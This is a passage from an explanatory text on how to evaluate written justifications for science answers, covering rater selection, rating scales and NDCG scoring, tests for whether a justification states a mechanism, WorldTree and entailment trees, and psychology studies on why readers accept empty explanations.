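The two authors who rated the 2017 justifications understood the science and the scale, but they had a stake in the outcome. Outside experts avoid this problem, but hiring them takes time and money. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to choose the better of two long answers and explain the choice. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes, and 260 judgements cost $845.

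Non-expert raters cost less than experts, but they notice different things. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' comments with 50 comments from non-expert raters in an earlier study. The experts brought up factual accuracy 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor twice as often for the experts (12 times against 6), while the non-experts relied more on concise wording and specific detail. The two groups had judged different answers, which may explain some of these differences. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was ease of understanding.

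Similarly, in the medical study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians separated the three models clearly, with ChatGPT ahead on accuracy and completeness, while ten lay people gave all three similarly favourable ratings. But the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, whereas the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The lay ratings may be right about those qualities. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

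Lay raters also seem to agree less with each other than experts do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies from AI models, agreement on three qualities ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 among lay raters and from 0.40 to 0.80 among experts. The ranges come from different statistics and samples, but the gap is wide.

Raters using the four-point scale have to know the inference, because someone who doesn't know it can't see that a step is missing. This favours experts, but experts also fill gaps without noticing, and may give a good rating to a text that would confuse a ten-year-old. Science teachers are a sensible compromise, since they know the material and have seen where pupils get stuck. Their ratings still only measure whether the text states the inference, so finding out whether pupils can follow it requires testing pupils.

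### One rating or several

A single overall rating is quick, but it lets raters reward whatever impresses them. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined 58,104 ratings from a forecasting tournament whose participants scored the usefulness of one another's written reasons from 1 to 5. The raters had a checklist of sound forecasting habits and had made forecasts on the same questions. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count) but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length had almost no relation to accuracy.

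The low figure for accuracy is partly due to luck, which affects any single forecast so much that even perfect ratings of the reasoning would correlate weakly with the outcome. But a score that AI models built from sixty reasoning patterns reached a correlation of 0.23 on the same texts, so the raters were missing something, and they evidently gave a lot of weight to length. The four-point scale offers some protection against this because its levels describe the inference, not general usefulness.

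The four-point scale combines relevance and completeness, although an explanation can have one without the other. Jansen and colleagues rated them separately in a 2021 study. They measured relevance as the share of facts in an explanation that bear on the question. For completeness, raters marked yes or no for whether the facts together formed a chain from the question to the answer without significant gaps. The raters checked explanations from three systems on 50 questions, with about eight facts in each explanation.

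| System | Relevant facts | Complete explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks facts and takes the top eight | 93% | 72% |
| Generates facts with a language model | 82% | 44% |
| Fills in hand-written patterns | 79% | 44% |

In the last two systems, about four in five facts were relevant, but fewer than half of the explanations were complete. On the four-point scale, the incomplete ones would be rated "half" or "topical", and the rating wouldn't show whether the system had chosen off-topic facts or had chosen relevant ones but left out a step. The scale also has no penalty for padding. A complete explanation with three irrelevant facts would still be rated "good", although a pupil would have to work out which facts to ignore.

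The yes/no judgements of completeness were quite repeatable. One author made them, and a science teacher who checked them agreed with 89%. That figure isn't corrected for chance, but it suggests that people can answer a yes/no question about gaps more consistently than they can choose among four levels of relevance.

Adding more ratings helps only if raters can apply them. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, 92.2% of coherence judgements had the same value, and 74.5% of error-type judgements fell into two categories. They dropped both fields. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), five specialists rated 27 AI-written rationales for industrial maintenance decisions from 0 to 10 on whether they cited the right principles and whether they matched how a technician would reason. Weighted kappa between pairs of raters was only 0.22 to 0.28, largely because one rater differed from the rest.

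Reporting agreement separately for each quality shows which ratings to trust. The 20 experts who rated 30 AI-generated lessons in *EduIllustrate* (2026) agreed strongly on logical coherence (at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure) and less on the clarity of the typography (0.67). Gaps in logic may be easier to agree on than the physics pilot suggests, perhaps because these raters didn't have to say exactly where the gap was.

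### Criteria set by domain experts

Raters disagree less about thresholds when someone has written down beforehand what a justification must contain. For school science, this could be one sentence for each question, such as "grass is a green plant, and green plants make their own food". In specialised fields, specialists have to write the criteria.

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) worked with ten specialists on seven tasks in medicine, astronomy and psychology. One task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. To save the specialists' time, an AI research tool first drafted a list of criteria from the literature. The specialists then removed mistakes, added what was missing, and revised the list until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 increases the risk.

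A rater compares the claims in an explanation with each criterion and labels the match complete, partial or none. "The patient is at risk because they are 72" is a complete match. So is "the patient is not at risk because they are 37", because it applies the same criterion correctly to a younger patient. "At risk because they are 64" is partial, because age is the right factor but 64 is below the threshold. In T-FIX, an AI model does the labelling, and the specialists each reviewed 10 to 20 claims from their task.

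The experts' objections show what a list of criteria can miss. The sepsis specialists pointed out that a high temperature or a fast breathing rate means little alone, since the formal criteria require several signs together, and that a risk factor isn't a diagnostic sign. An astronomer would not accept fading brightness across all wavelengths as full support for one type of supernova, because many short-lived events fade that way. The astronomers were also dissatisfied with explanations that only ruled out other objects.

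An explanation can also match the criteria without stating the inference. For example, it could correctly mention the patient's age, temperature and blood pressure without connecting them to the prediction. It would do well against the list, and a rater using the four-point scale could reasonably call it "half".

### From ratings to a score

A system that offers several justifications for each answer needs a rule for combining their ratings. The simplest is to count only the top justification, which reflects what a reader who stops there would get. On that measure, the system in the comparison by Sharp and colleagues gave a good justification for 61% of the questions, against 52% for the baseline.

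The lenient 2017 rule of Jansen and colleagues requires only one good justification among several, and when it is applied to the top five, the figures rise to 74% and 64%. For 13 of the 100 questions, the new system had found a good justification but ranked it below a worse one. Counting only the best justification favours long lists. If each justification had an independent 50% chance of being good, at least one of five would be good for 97% of questions. The real increase was much smaller, presumably because some questions had no good sentence among the candidates. When a language model writes a single justification, an evaluator who samples five and reports the best is describing a text that most readers won't see.

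Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, uses all the ratings and gives more weight to the top of the list. Sharp and colleagues assign a gain of 3 to good, 2 to half, 1 to topical and 0 to off-topic. The evaluator divides each gain by log2(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. For example, if a system returns five justifications rated topical, good, half, off-topic and topical, the total is 4.28, the best order of those five would total 5.19, and the NDCG is 0.82.

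| Rank | Divisor | Actual rating | Gain ÷ divisor | Best order | Gain ÷ divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Topical | 1.00 | Good | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | Good | 1.89 | Half | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | Half | 1.00 | Topical | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | Off-topic | 0.00 | Topical | 0.43 |
| 5 | 2.58 | Topical | 0.39 | Off-topic | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 4.28 | | 5.19 |

The NDCG is 4.28 / 5.19, or about 0.82. Swapping the first two justifications would raise it to 0.97.

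A score of 0.82 seems high for a list that opens with a text that doesn't answer the question. It is high partly because NDCG compares the list with the best order of the same five texts, so five topical justifications would score a perfect 1.0. Comparing the list with five good justifications instead would lower the score to 0.48. The score is also high because a topical text gets a third of the gain of a good one. With gains of 1 for good, 0.5 for half and 0 for the rest, the example scores 0.67. A common variant of the formula replaces each gain g with 2^g − 1, which gives 0.74 with the original gains. An NDCG score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the gains, the formula and the list that counts as ideal.

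Sharp and colleagues reported an average NDCG of 0.62 for their system and 0.55 for the baseline. They state the gains and cite a textbook for the formula but don't specify the ideal list, so the 0.62 is hard to compare with results from other studies. The difference between their two systems is easier to interpret, and it is the only one of the three comparisons they mark as statistically significant. The share of good top justifications is easier to understand than NDCG, but the nine-point gap is based on 100 questions.

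## Checking that a justification states the mechanism and not just the topic

A justification can be true, on topic and full of words from the question without explaining why the answer is correct. In one eighth-grade question that Sharp and colleagues analysed, Mr. Harris mows his lawn twice a month and thinks it is better to leave the clippings on the ground. Pupils must pick the most likely long-term effect on the lawn, and the answer is that the clippings will provide needed nutrients. The table gives three invented justifications. Its last column shows how many of the distinct nouns, verbs and adjectives in each one also appear in the question or the answer.

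| Label | Justification | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Clippings left on the ground decompose, and decomposing plants release nutrients that grass can use. | 4 of 9 |
| Vague | A lawn needs nutrients over the long term, and its nutrients come from the ground. | 6 of 7 |
| Plain | Cut grass rots where it falls, and what remains feeds the roots. | 0 of 7 |

All three texts are true. The vague text shares the most words, but it is the only one that doesn't explain the answer, because it never connects the clippings to the nutrients. The plain text would satisfy most teachers, though it shares no words.

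### What counts as a mechanism

The vague text lacks a mechanism. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, the philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from starting conditions to an end state. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what those things do. When a cell copies its DNA, for example, each activity sets up the next. The double helix unwinds, which exposes slightly charged chemical units called bases. Matching bases then bond to the exposed ones, and after a few more stages there are two helices.

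Machamer and colleagues write such a sequence as A → B → C and locate the explanation in the arrows, which stand for activities. A missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation. For the lawn, the sequence is: clippings on the ground → decomposing clippings → nutrients in the soil → grass that takes them up. The vague text names several of the right entities (lawn, nutrients, ground) but has no arrow from the clippings to anything.

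A rater can often tell whether a justification states a mechanism by looking at its verbs. Machamer and colleagues, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, argue that "cause" is a very general word that means little until someone replaces it with a more specific one, such as "push", "dry" or "burn". Penicillin cures pneumonia because of something it does, so naming penicillin doesn't explain the cure. "Decompose" and "release" are specific in this way. "Affects", "plays a role in" and "is important for" usually stand in for a specific activity that the justification hasn't stated.

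How far down a justification must go depends on the reader. Machamer and colleagues observe that explanations in each field stop at entities and activities the field treats as unproblematic, so molecular biologists rarely explain a chemical bond in terms of quantum physics. School science has stopping points too. *Mechanistic reasoning in science education*, a review of 60 studies published from 2006 to 2021, found that researchers' definitions of mechanistic reasoning in pupils share three elements: causality, entities with their activities, and entities at least one level of scale below the thing to be explained. The review also lists identifying and using entities that pupils cannot observe among their main difficulties. The textbook justification leaves out the bacteria and fungi that do the decomposing. A university biology teacher might call it incomplete for that reason, but few fifth-grade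 teachers would.

Philosophers disagree about whether a reliable regularity is enough for an explanation. Hempel's account asks for a general law that connects one event to another. Machamer and colleagues reject the view, which they trace to Hume and the logical empiricists, that understanding a mechanism consists only of knowing its regularities. They hold that a mechanism's activities provide the explanation and that the regularities merely result from them. Consider the justification "Lawns gain nutrients whenever their owners leave the clippings." It is general and roughly true, and a pupil could use it to predict what will happen on the next lawn, but she still couldn't say what happens to the clippings. "Half" seems about right on the four-point scale, though a strict follower of Hempel could argue for more.

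Machamer and colleagues confine their definition to molecular biology and neurobiology, and they don't claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions, preferring descriptions that fit how scientists use the word "mechanism". Some exam questions have answers that don't depend on a process. One asks what the movement of soil by wind or water is called, and "erosion" is correct because of what the word means. For questions like this, the "mechanism" is the rule or definition, and the arrow is the step that applies it to the case. The justification for "grass" in the producer question has this form.

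A justification can also state a mechanism that doesn't exist. In 1954 James Watson, building on physicist George Gamow's idea, proposed that RNA contains differently shaped holes, that a particular amino acid fits into each, and that neighbouring amino acids then bond to form a protein. The proposal described entities and activities that could have put amino acids in order. But the RNA in ribosomes, where cells build proteins, turned out to be very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues say the proposal made protein synthesis intelligible but was incorrect. Raters therefore need to judge soundness separately from whether a justification states a mechanism.

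Rewarding correctness alone can discourage students from reasoning about mechanisms. In *Making classroom assessment more accountable to scientific reasoning*, Russ, Coffey and colleagues (2008) present an excerpt from a second-grade class in which a girl offers an incorrect explanation that nevertheless describes a mechanism. Her teacher gives priority to the textbook answer, and she stops trying to work out the mechanism and starts quoting terms she doesn't understand. A rater who looked for the right vocabulary would prefer her later replies. This is a single excerpt used as an illustration, but language models have learned from a great deal of text and can supply correct vocabulary much more easily than a second grader can.

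### Why shared words mislead

Lexical overlap carries some information, since a sentence that shares no words with a question is usually about something else. The search engine in Sharp and colleagues' system picked 50 candidate sentences by looking for words from the question and a possible answer, with the answer's words weighted four times as heavily. Giving the re-ranking network measures of word overlap and sentence length in addition to the search scores raised its accuracy on the development questions from 50.7% to 53.4%.

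Sharp and colleagues examined 30 questions that the system had answered incorrectly. In 16 of them, it had preferred a short text that shared many words with the question and the chosen answer. In 13, including the lawn question, the correct answer required complex inference. A question could fall into both groups. For half of the 30, the system had ranked a good justification among its top five but had put another text higher.

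One question was about what mainly explains why the time between night and day varies through the year. The correct answer is the angle of Earth's tilt, and the system had a good flashcard for it, which attributed short winter days to the extreme angle at which the sun's rays strike the tilted Earth. Instead, the system chose Earth's distance from the sun, based on a flashcard that reads "Is light year time or distance? Distance". Three of that card's four content words ("year", "time" and "distance") appear in the question or the chosen answer. Only four of the good flashcard's eleven content words ("day", "Earth", "angle" and "tilt") appear in the question or the correct answer. The other seven include "winter", "sun", "rays" and "axis", which are needed to explain the mechanism. Penalising words that don't appear in the question or answer therefore penalises words that describe the mechanism.

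With only thirty questions in the sample, the true share of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The sample also contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often the same preference led the system to the right one, though the gain in accuracy suggests that this happened fairly often. Overlap may therefore be useful for choosing an answer but a poor guide for judging the reason.

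Counting shared words also ignores how the words fit together. Two of the 30 questions depended on word order, for example to distinguish mass divided by acceleration from acceleration divided by mass. Jansen and colleagues found a worse case in their 2017 system, which was asked for an example of a chemical change and chose ice cream melting over milk souring. Its justification began "Melting of ice is a physical change, not a chemical change," which contains almost all the relevant words but contradicts the answer.

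Good justifications can also share few words with the answer they support. In an example from Sharp and colleagues, the question asks which event is a response to an internal stimulus. The correct option describes guard cells in a tomato leaf closing when there is little water in the roots. The justification is that plants use hormones to send internal signals in response to things like a lack of water. It shares only "plant" and "water" with the correct option, but it provides the link the question needs, that a shortage of water inside the plant counts as an internal stimulus.

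Jansen and colleagues measured this effect across a larger set. Their system joined sentences that shared words and sorted the shared words into three types: key words from the question, key words from the answer, and other words. The two sentences about grass share only words of the third type, "green" and "plant". The table shows how many types of shared word connected the sentences in each justification that raters had marked as good.

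| Types of shared word | Good justifications, question answered correctly | Good justifications, question answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31.0% | 57.6% |
| Two | 56.3% | 39.4% |
| Three | 12.7% | 3.0% |

The system recognised good justifications best when several kinds of shared words connected their parts. Jansen and colleagues point out that less connected justifications aren't necessarily worse, only harder for their method to detect. Weak connections may not have caused the errors, because the questions with weakly connected justifications may also have been harder in other ways. But individual errors suggest that word matching contributed. For example, the system missed a good justification for dew as an example of water condensing because it treated "condensing" and "condensation" as unrelated words. Among the wrongly answered questions for which the system had a good justification,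 16% involved failures of this kind. In 33%, the chosen answer's justification contained a very long sentence, such as a chapter's opening list of key words, which can match almost any question on the subject. Excessive length isn't the only problem, since Sharp and colleagues' system preferred texts that were too short.

### Which questions lack good justifications

Jansen and colleagues also sorted their sample of wrongly answered questions by the kind of inference each one needed. Retrieval questions ask for a fact or definition. General inference questions require a simple rule or some knowledge of causes, such as recognising that a girl eating an apple is taking in nutrients. Model-based questions require knowing how a process works, such as which form of energy becomes sound when a baby shakes a rattle.

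Their text reads the results as success rates, so that 58% of retrieval questions, 29% of general inference questions and 13% of model-based questions had a good justification among the top six. But these three figures add up to 100, as do the figures for the questions without a good justification. They must be shares of each group of questions. The success rates can be worked out because 45.1% of the whole sample had a good justification. For retrieval questions, the calculation is

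(0.451 × 58) / (0.451 × 58 + 0.549 × 23) = 0.67

| Inference needed | Share of questions with a good justification | Share of questions without one | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 58% | 23% | 67% |
| General inference | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Model-based | 13% | 34% | 24% |

The correction makes the system look somewhat better on every question type but doesn't change their order. The system still found good justifications least often for questions whose answers are explained by a process. Current language models write their own text instead of finding it, so these rates are of historical interest. The warning for raters still applies, because a fluent paragraph that repeats the question's terms gives the same false impression of relevance.

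### Four tests for a stated mechanism

Four tests help a rater look past the vocabulary. The rater marks the fact that links the question to the answer, then removes it and asks whether the answer still follows. Next, the rater replaces the answer with a wrong option and asks whether the text seems to fit equally well. Last, the rater checks whether the text uses the details of the case, most easily by changing one of them. The table applies the tests to the three lawn justifications, using an invented wrong option and an invented change of detail.

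| Test | Textbook | Vague | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the linking fact | Clippings decompose, and decomposing plants release nutrients | Nothing to mark | Cut grass rots, and what remains feeds the roots |
| Remove it | The answer no longer follows | The answer never followed | The answer no longer follows |
| Swap in "It will use up nutrients that the lawn needs" | The text contradicts this option | The text fits as well as before | The text contradicts this option |
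| Suppose Mr. Harris bags the clippings and takes them away | The text no longer applies | The text applies as before | The text no longer applies |

Marking is harder when a justification has more than one link. The textbook version has two, and a rater who marks only the release of nutrients may not notice if a different text leaves out decomposition. A rater who first writes the links down as arrows, as Machamer and colleagues do, can check the text against them. The physics raters in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot agreed much less on where an error was than on whether there was one, so two raters may well mark different sentences, but this matters less than whether both can find something to mark.

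The removal test depends on the rater's knowledge. Without its opening clause, the textbook version reads "Decomposing plants release nutrients that grass can use", and most adults will supply the missing step. A rater therefore has to decide in advance what the intended reader knows. The test is also less reliable when a text makes the same point twice, because removing one copy changes nothing.

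A legal study shows how much repetition can matter. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which laws apply to a court case and to pick out the sentences in the case description that weighed most in each prediction. They then ran the model twice more, once without those sentences and once with only those sentences.

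| Cases | Prediction disappeared without the chosen sentences | Prediction survived on the chosen sentences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 12.2% | 90.2% |

In the European cases, the chosen sentences were nearly always sufficient for the prediction but seldom necessary. Pawar and colleagues suggest that this is because the European case descriptions are longer and repetitive. Their experiment involved no readers and measured what the model relies on, which is a question of faithfulness. But a rater can apply both tests when reading, by asking whether the answer follows from the marked fact alone and whether it still follows without that fact. For the second test, the rater should also remove every restatement of the fact.

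The swap works only if the wrong option is close to the right one. If the alternative were "It will keep insects off the lawn," the vague text would seem to support the correct answer, just because it contains the word "nutrients". Exam questions usually come with suitable alternatives, because their writers lure pupils with wrong options strongly associated with the question or the correct answer. For free-form questions, the rater has to write a close alternative.

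Jansen and colleagues' system produced a justification that covered a question's topic but not the mechanism behind its answer. The question was about what would reduce the number of polar bears in the Arctic, and the options included a fall in the fish population (correct) and a fall in the human population. The system gave the same two dictionary sentences for both options, one describing a polar bear as a big, white Arctic bear and the other defining the population of a place. It left out that bears eat fish, that this makes fish their prey, and that predator numbers fall when prey numbers fall. Without these facts, the justification gave readers no reason to choose fish over humans.

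The fourth test is for justifications that would suit any case of the same kind. Pawar and colleagues also asked two language models, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, to explain whether a law applied to a case, and rated explanations of correct predictions from 0 to 2. Satisfactory explanations that used specific details of the case got a 2. One explanation for a breach of the ban on torture got a 1 for being too generic, since it only described the events as a special case of what the ban covers. Another, which linked the ban on discrimination to a state-run company's refusal to hire a woman because of her sex, got a 2.

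Details can be wrong, however. In another case, an explanation named four people as participants in an assault, but they were the victim's relatives and had not been involved. It scored 0, although it would look specific to anyone who hadn't read the file. Such failures were uncommon, at 7 of 150 for Mistral 7B and 4 of 150 for GPT-4o mini. The raters were co-authors and didn't rate explanations of wrong predictions, where one would expect more errors.

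A detail in a question is relevant if changing it would change the answer. Jansen and colleagues discuss a question about which tools could determine the speed of turtles walking along a path. The question is about measuring speed, and the turtles only make it concrete. Likewise, the fact that Mr. Harris mows twice a month has no bearing on the answer, so a justification that repeats it shares more words with the question without giving any more of the reason. Bagging the clippings is a good alteration to try because it would change the answer, while mowing three times a month would not.

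A false justification can pass all four tests. "Clippings pull nitrogen out of the air and pass it down to the roots" is untrue, but it has a linking fact, needs that fact, excludes the wrong option and depends on the clippings. The tests detect a missing mechanism, but someone who knows the subject still has to check whether a stated mechanism is true.

### What each fact contributes

A justification for a school question may need more facts than one would guess. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations for 1,680 multiple-choice questions from third to fifth grade, averaging 6.3 sentences each. They drew the sentences from a store of 4,950 facts in 62 tables, each covering one kind of relation, such as causes, changes or what kind of thing something is. They also gave each sentence a role. The table shows an example for a question about what happens as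 the kinetic energy of water molecules increases. The answer is that liquid water becomes water vapour.

| Role | Purpose | Facts in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Central | States the science the question is testing | As a molecule's kinetic energy increases, temperature increases. Boiling means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy. |
| Grounding | Connects general terms to the specific things in the question | Water is a kind of liquid. Above 100 degrees Celsius it is a gas, water vapour. |
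| Lexical glue | Connects words with similar meanings | To add means to increase. Temperature is a measure of heat energy. |
| Background | Adds context | Matter is made of molecules. |

Central facts usually contain the mechanism, and grounding facts supply what the fourth test checks for. *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) counted the facts in most of the collection and found 3,705 uses of central facts, 2,131 of grounding facts and 1,612 of lexical glue, so central facts make up only about half of these. A system could reproduce much of a human explanation, including connecting facts like "rain is a kind of water", without stating why the answer is correct. An evaluator who compares a justification with a WorldTree explanation should give the central facts more weight, or at least count them separately.

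*Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), which also draws on the collection, treats central and grounding facts as the core and describes background and lexical glue as not strictly required for the inference. The boiling example makes this doubtful for glue. One of its central facts is about temperature and the other is about adding heat energy, and only the sentence calling temperature a measure of heat energy connects them. Many readers would make the connection without that sentence, but a program working strictly from the sentences could not. The sentence is also loose physics, since heat and temperature are different quantities, so a fact added to bridge two words can itself introduce an error.

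Every sentence in a WorldTree explanation must share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence in the explanation. This requirement is reasonable when people choose the facts, because they also check that the facts belong together. Programs that rely on shared words alone tend to wander off the subject, a problem known as semantic drift. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a program that tries to work out whether apples are a kind of fruit and picks up a sentence about Apple computers. They note that few systems of the time could combine more than two facts before drifting.

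Writing the explanations also required deciding how much to spell out. The paper gives the example of a question about which characteristic would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire. The answer is thick bark. A teacher may need to be told only that bark is a protective covering. For a fourth-grade pupil, the explanation adds that thicker things resist damage better. For a five-year-old, it also has to mention that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. An even more detailed level, which the paper calls first principles, includes facts such as that protecting a living thing is good for its survival.

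WorldTree's explanations are meant to fall between the last two levels because they were designed to train computer programs, which can't be assumed to have any background knowledge. This is usually more than a human reader needs, so evaluators should tell raters which level to expect.

### Entailment trees and gaps in human explanations

Unlike a list of facts, an entailment tree shows which facts combine to support which conclusion. It starts from single facts, each step combines a few statements into a new one that is supposed to follow from them, and the last step arrives at the answer. Here is a tree for the lawn question.

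| Step | Statements combined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clippings are pieces of cut grass. Grass is a plant. | Clippings are plant material. |
| 2 | Clippings are plant material. Dead plant material on the ground decomposes. | Clippings left on the ground decompose. |
| 3 | Clippings left on the ground decompose. Decomposing plant material releases nutrients into the soil. | Clippings left on the ground release nutrients into the soil. |
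| 4 | Clippings left on the ground release nutrients into the soil. Grass takes the nutrients it needs from the soil. | Leaving the clippings provides the lawn with needed nutrients. |

The tree makes the removal test much more exact. Deleting the fact that decomposing plants release nutrients makes step 3 fail and leaves step 4 unsupported, while steps 1 and 2 still hold. Two raters can also disagree about a particular step rather than the whole text. But someone has to write the tree, and few people would want to read one instead of the textbook sentence.

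Step 2 also has a gap, because the rule is about dead plant material and the tree doesn't include the fact that cut grass is dead. The gap is minor and can be fixed by adding that fact, but a casual reader could miss it, and people who write explanations by hand often leave gaps like it.

Researchers judge machine explanations against human ones, on the assumption that a human-written explanation gives premises from which the correct answer logically follows. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) examines this assumption and proposes a method for measuring how far the human explanations in a collection entail their answers.

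The boiling example would fail a strict check. Its facts establish that temperature rises with the energy of the molecules and that water is a gas above 100 degrees, but not that the water ever gets that hot. Water that warms from 20 to 30 degrees satisfies every premise without boiling.

Adding premises until the answer follows with certainty can make a justification very long, because everyday generalisations have exceptions and each exception needs another premise. The ghost pipe was one exception, and a thick enough layer of clippings can smother a lawn. Explanations written this way soon approach the level of first principles, which Jansen and colleagues decided was too laborious for the people writing them. The lawn question is only about the most likely effect, and requiring strict proof for a question like that would rule out almost every justification a good teacher gives.

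It's more practical to ask whether a gap would give the intended reader a wrong idea. The missing fact about cut grass wouldn't, but the gap in the boiling example might, because a pupil could conclude that water turns to vapour only above 100 degrees, although puddles dry up on mild days. The answer also holds for lukewarm water, since faster molecules escape more easily from the surface. A justification that explained this would be better than the human one for that case, but it would match few of the reference facts and would probably score lower on a metric based on shared words.

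## Why readers accept explanations that explain nothing

A rater may need several minutes to mark the links in a justification and swap in a wrong answer. Asking readers "Is this convincing?" takes seconds, but their answers don't show what convinced them. The vague text about Mr. Harris's lawn doesn't explain why clippings provide nutrients, so a reader who finds it convincing must be responding to something else. She may like its textbook vocabulary, or she may have already believed the answer.

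Psychologists have studied why people accept empty explanations since the 1970s by giving them texts that differ only in a feature with no bearing on the reason. If people accept one version more often, the difference can't come from a better explanation.

### An empty reason at the copying machine

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested spoken requests on 120 adults about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go first, with 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copying machine. The rest of the request stayed the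 same. Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic".

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues found that when the favour was small, an empty reason worked as well as a real one. They concluded that people often comply out of habit when a request comes with a reason, without taking in what the reason is. When the favour was large, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

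The groups were small, however, and only five more people complied after hearing the empty reason than after hearing none. A Fisher's exact test on those two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Langer and colleagues got a significant result by comparing both groups that heard a reason with the group that heard none. They also acknowledged that people may have been thinking about something other than the reason. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication in four studies, found that compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, so people do take in some of the content.

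Letting someone go first at a copier is also very different from accepting an explanation. The experiment is most useful as a warning about raters who have no stake in their answers. A paid rater reading her two-hundredth science justification is roughly like someone granting a small favour, while a patient deciding about surgery is closer to someone granting a large one.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a familiar form can be enough to get people to comply with a request. Langer and colleagues sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked them only to return it to a room that didn't exist. The secretaries' usual memos were unsigned requests. Of those who received the memo in that form, 90% sent it back, compared with 60% of those who received it in other forms. Only ten secretaries received the usual form, and the difference is significant only in a one-sided test. But the possibility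 deserves attention because language models are very good at producing the usual form of an explanation.

### Neuroscience that adds nothing

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested written explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes good explanations that gave a mechanism and bad ones that restated the finding, each shown with and without neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) gives an example about the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know. The version with neuroscience also mentioned frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

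The readers were 81 novices in the first of the three experiments and experts in another. The added neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to novices but not to experts. An evaluator who used only novices' ratings could therefore score a circular explanation too high because it mentions the brain.

Direct comparison helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes later studies by Weisberg's group in which people chose between a good and a bad explanation. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough to produce this effect, even without technical terms. In a further study, irrelevant neuroscience raised non-experts' ratings, especially of bad explanations, while experts judged that it made the good ones worse.

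Adding neuroscience also makes a text longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists this among several preferences that have little to do with accuracy, including one for explanations that name more causes. Length doesn't seem to account for the whole effect, but an evaluator has to compare versions of equal length to find out what else contributes.

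Attempts to replicate these effects have had mixed results. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reported that attempts to replicate the persuasive effects of irrelevant neuroscience and of brain images had largely failed. The evidence is weakest for images. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little support for brain images having an unusual influence on readers, and pointed out that Weisberg and colleagues never tested images. Later studies by Weisberg's group and the work on jargon below mostly support the original finding for added text, at least when the explanations are poor.

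In their own two experiments, Scurich and Shniderman found that readers' prior beliefs also influenced ratings. People who read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study judged the study sound when its outcome agreed with what they already believed, and gave the identical study poor marks when it didn't. Readers of a justification may do the same, so an evaluator should ask them which answer they favour before showing them the text.

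### Naming the thing to be explained

In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. The examiners applaud. "Clippings feed the lawn because of their fertilising properties" is the same kind of explanation.

Giffin and colleagues tested whether a name alone makes an explanation more satisfying. In their first experiment, 160 adults each read a short story about someone's odd behaviour. In one, a man named Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half the readers read that Randy has "a tendency to imitate the actions of others and obey commands". The other half read that he has Depathapy, a name the researchers had invented, followed by the same description of the tendency. People found the explanations with the name more satisfying.

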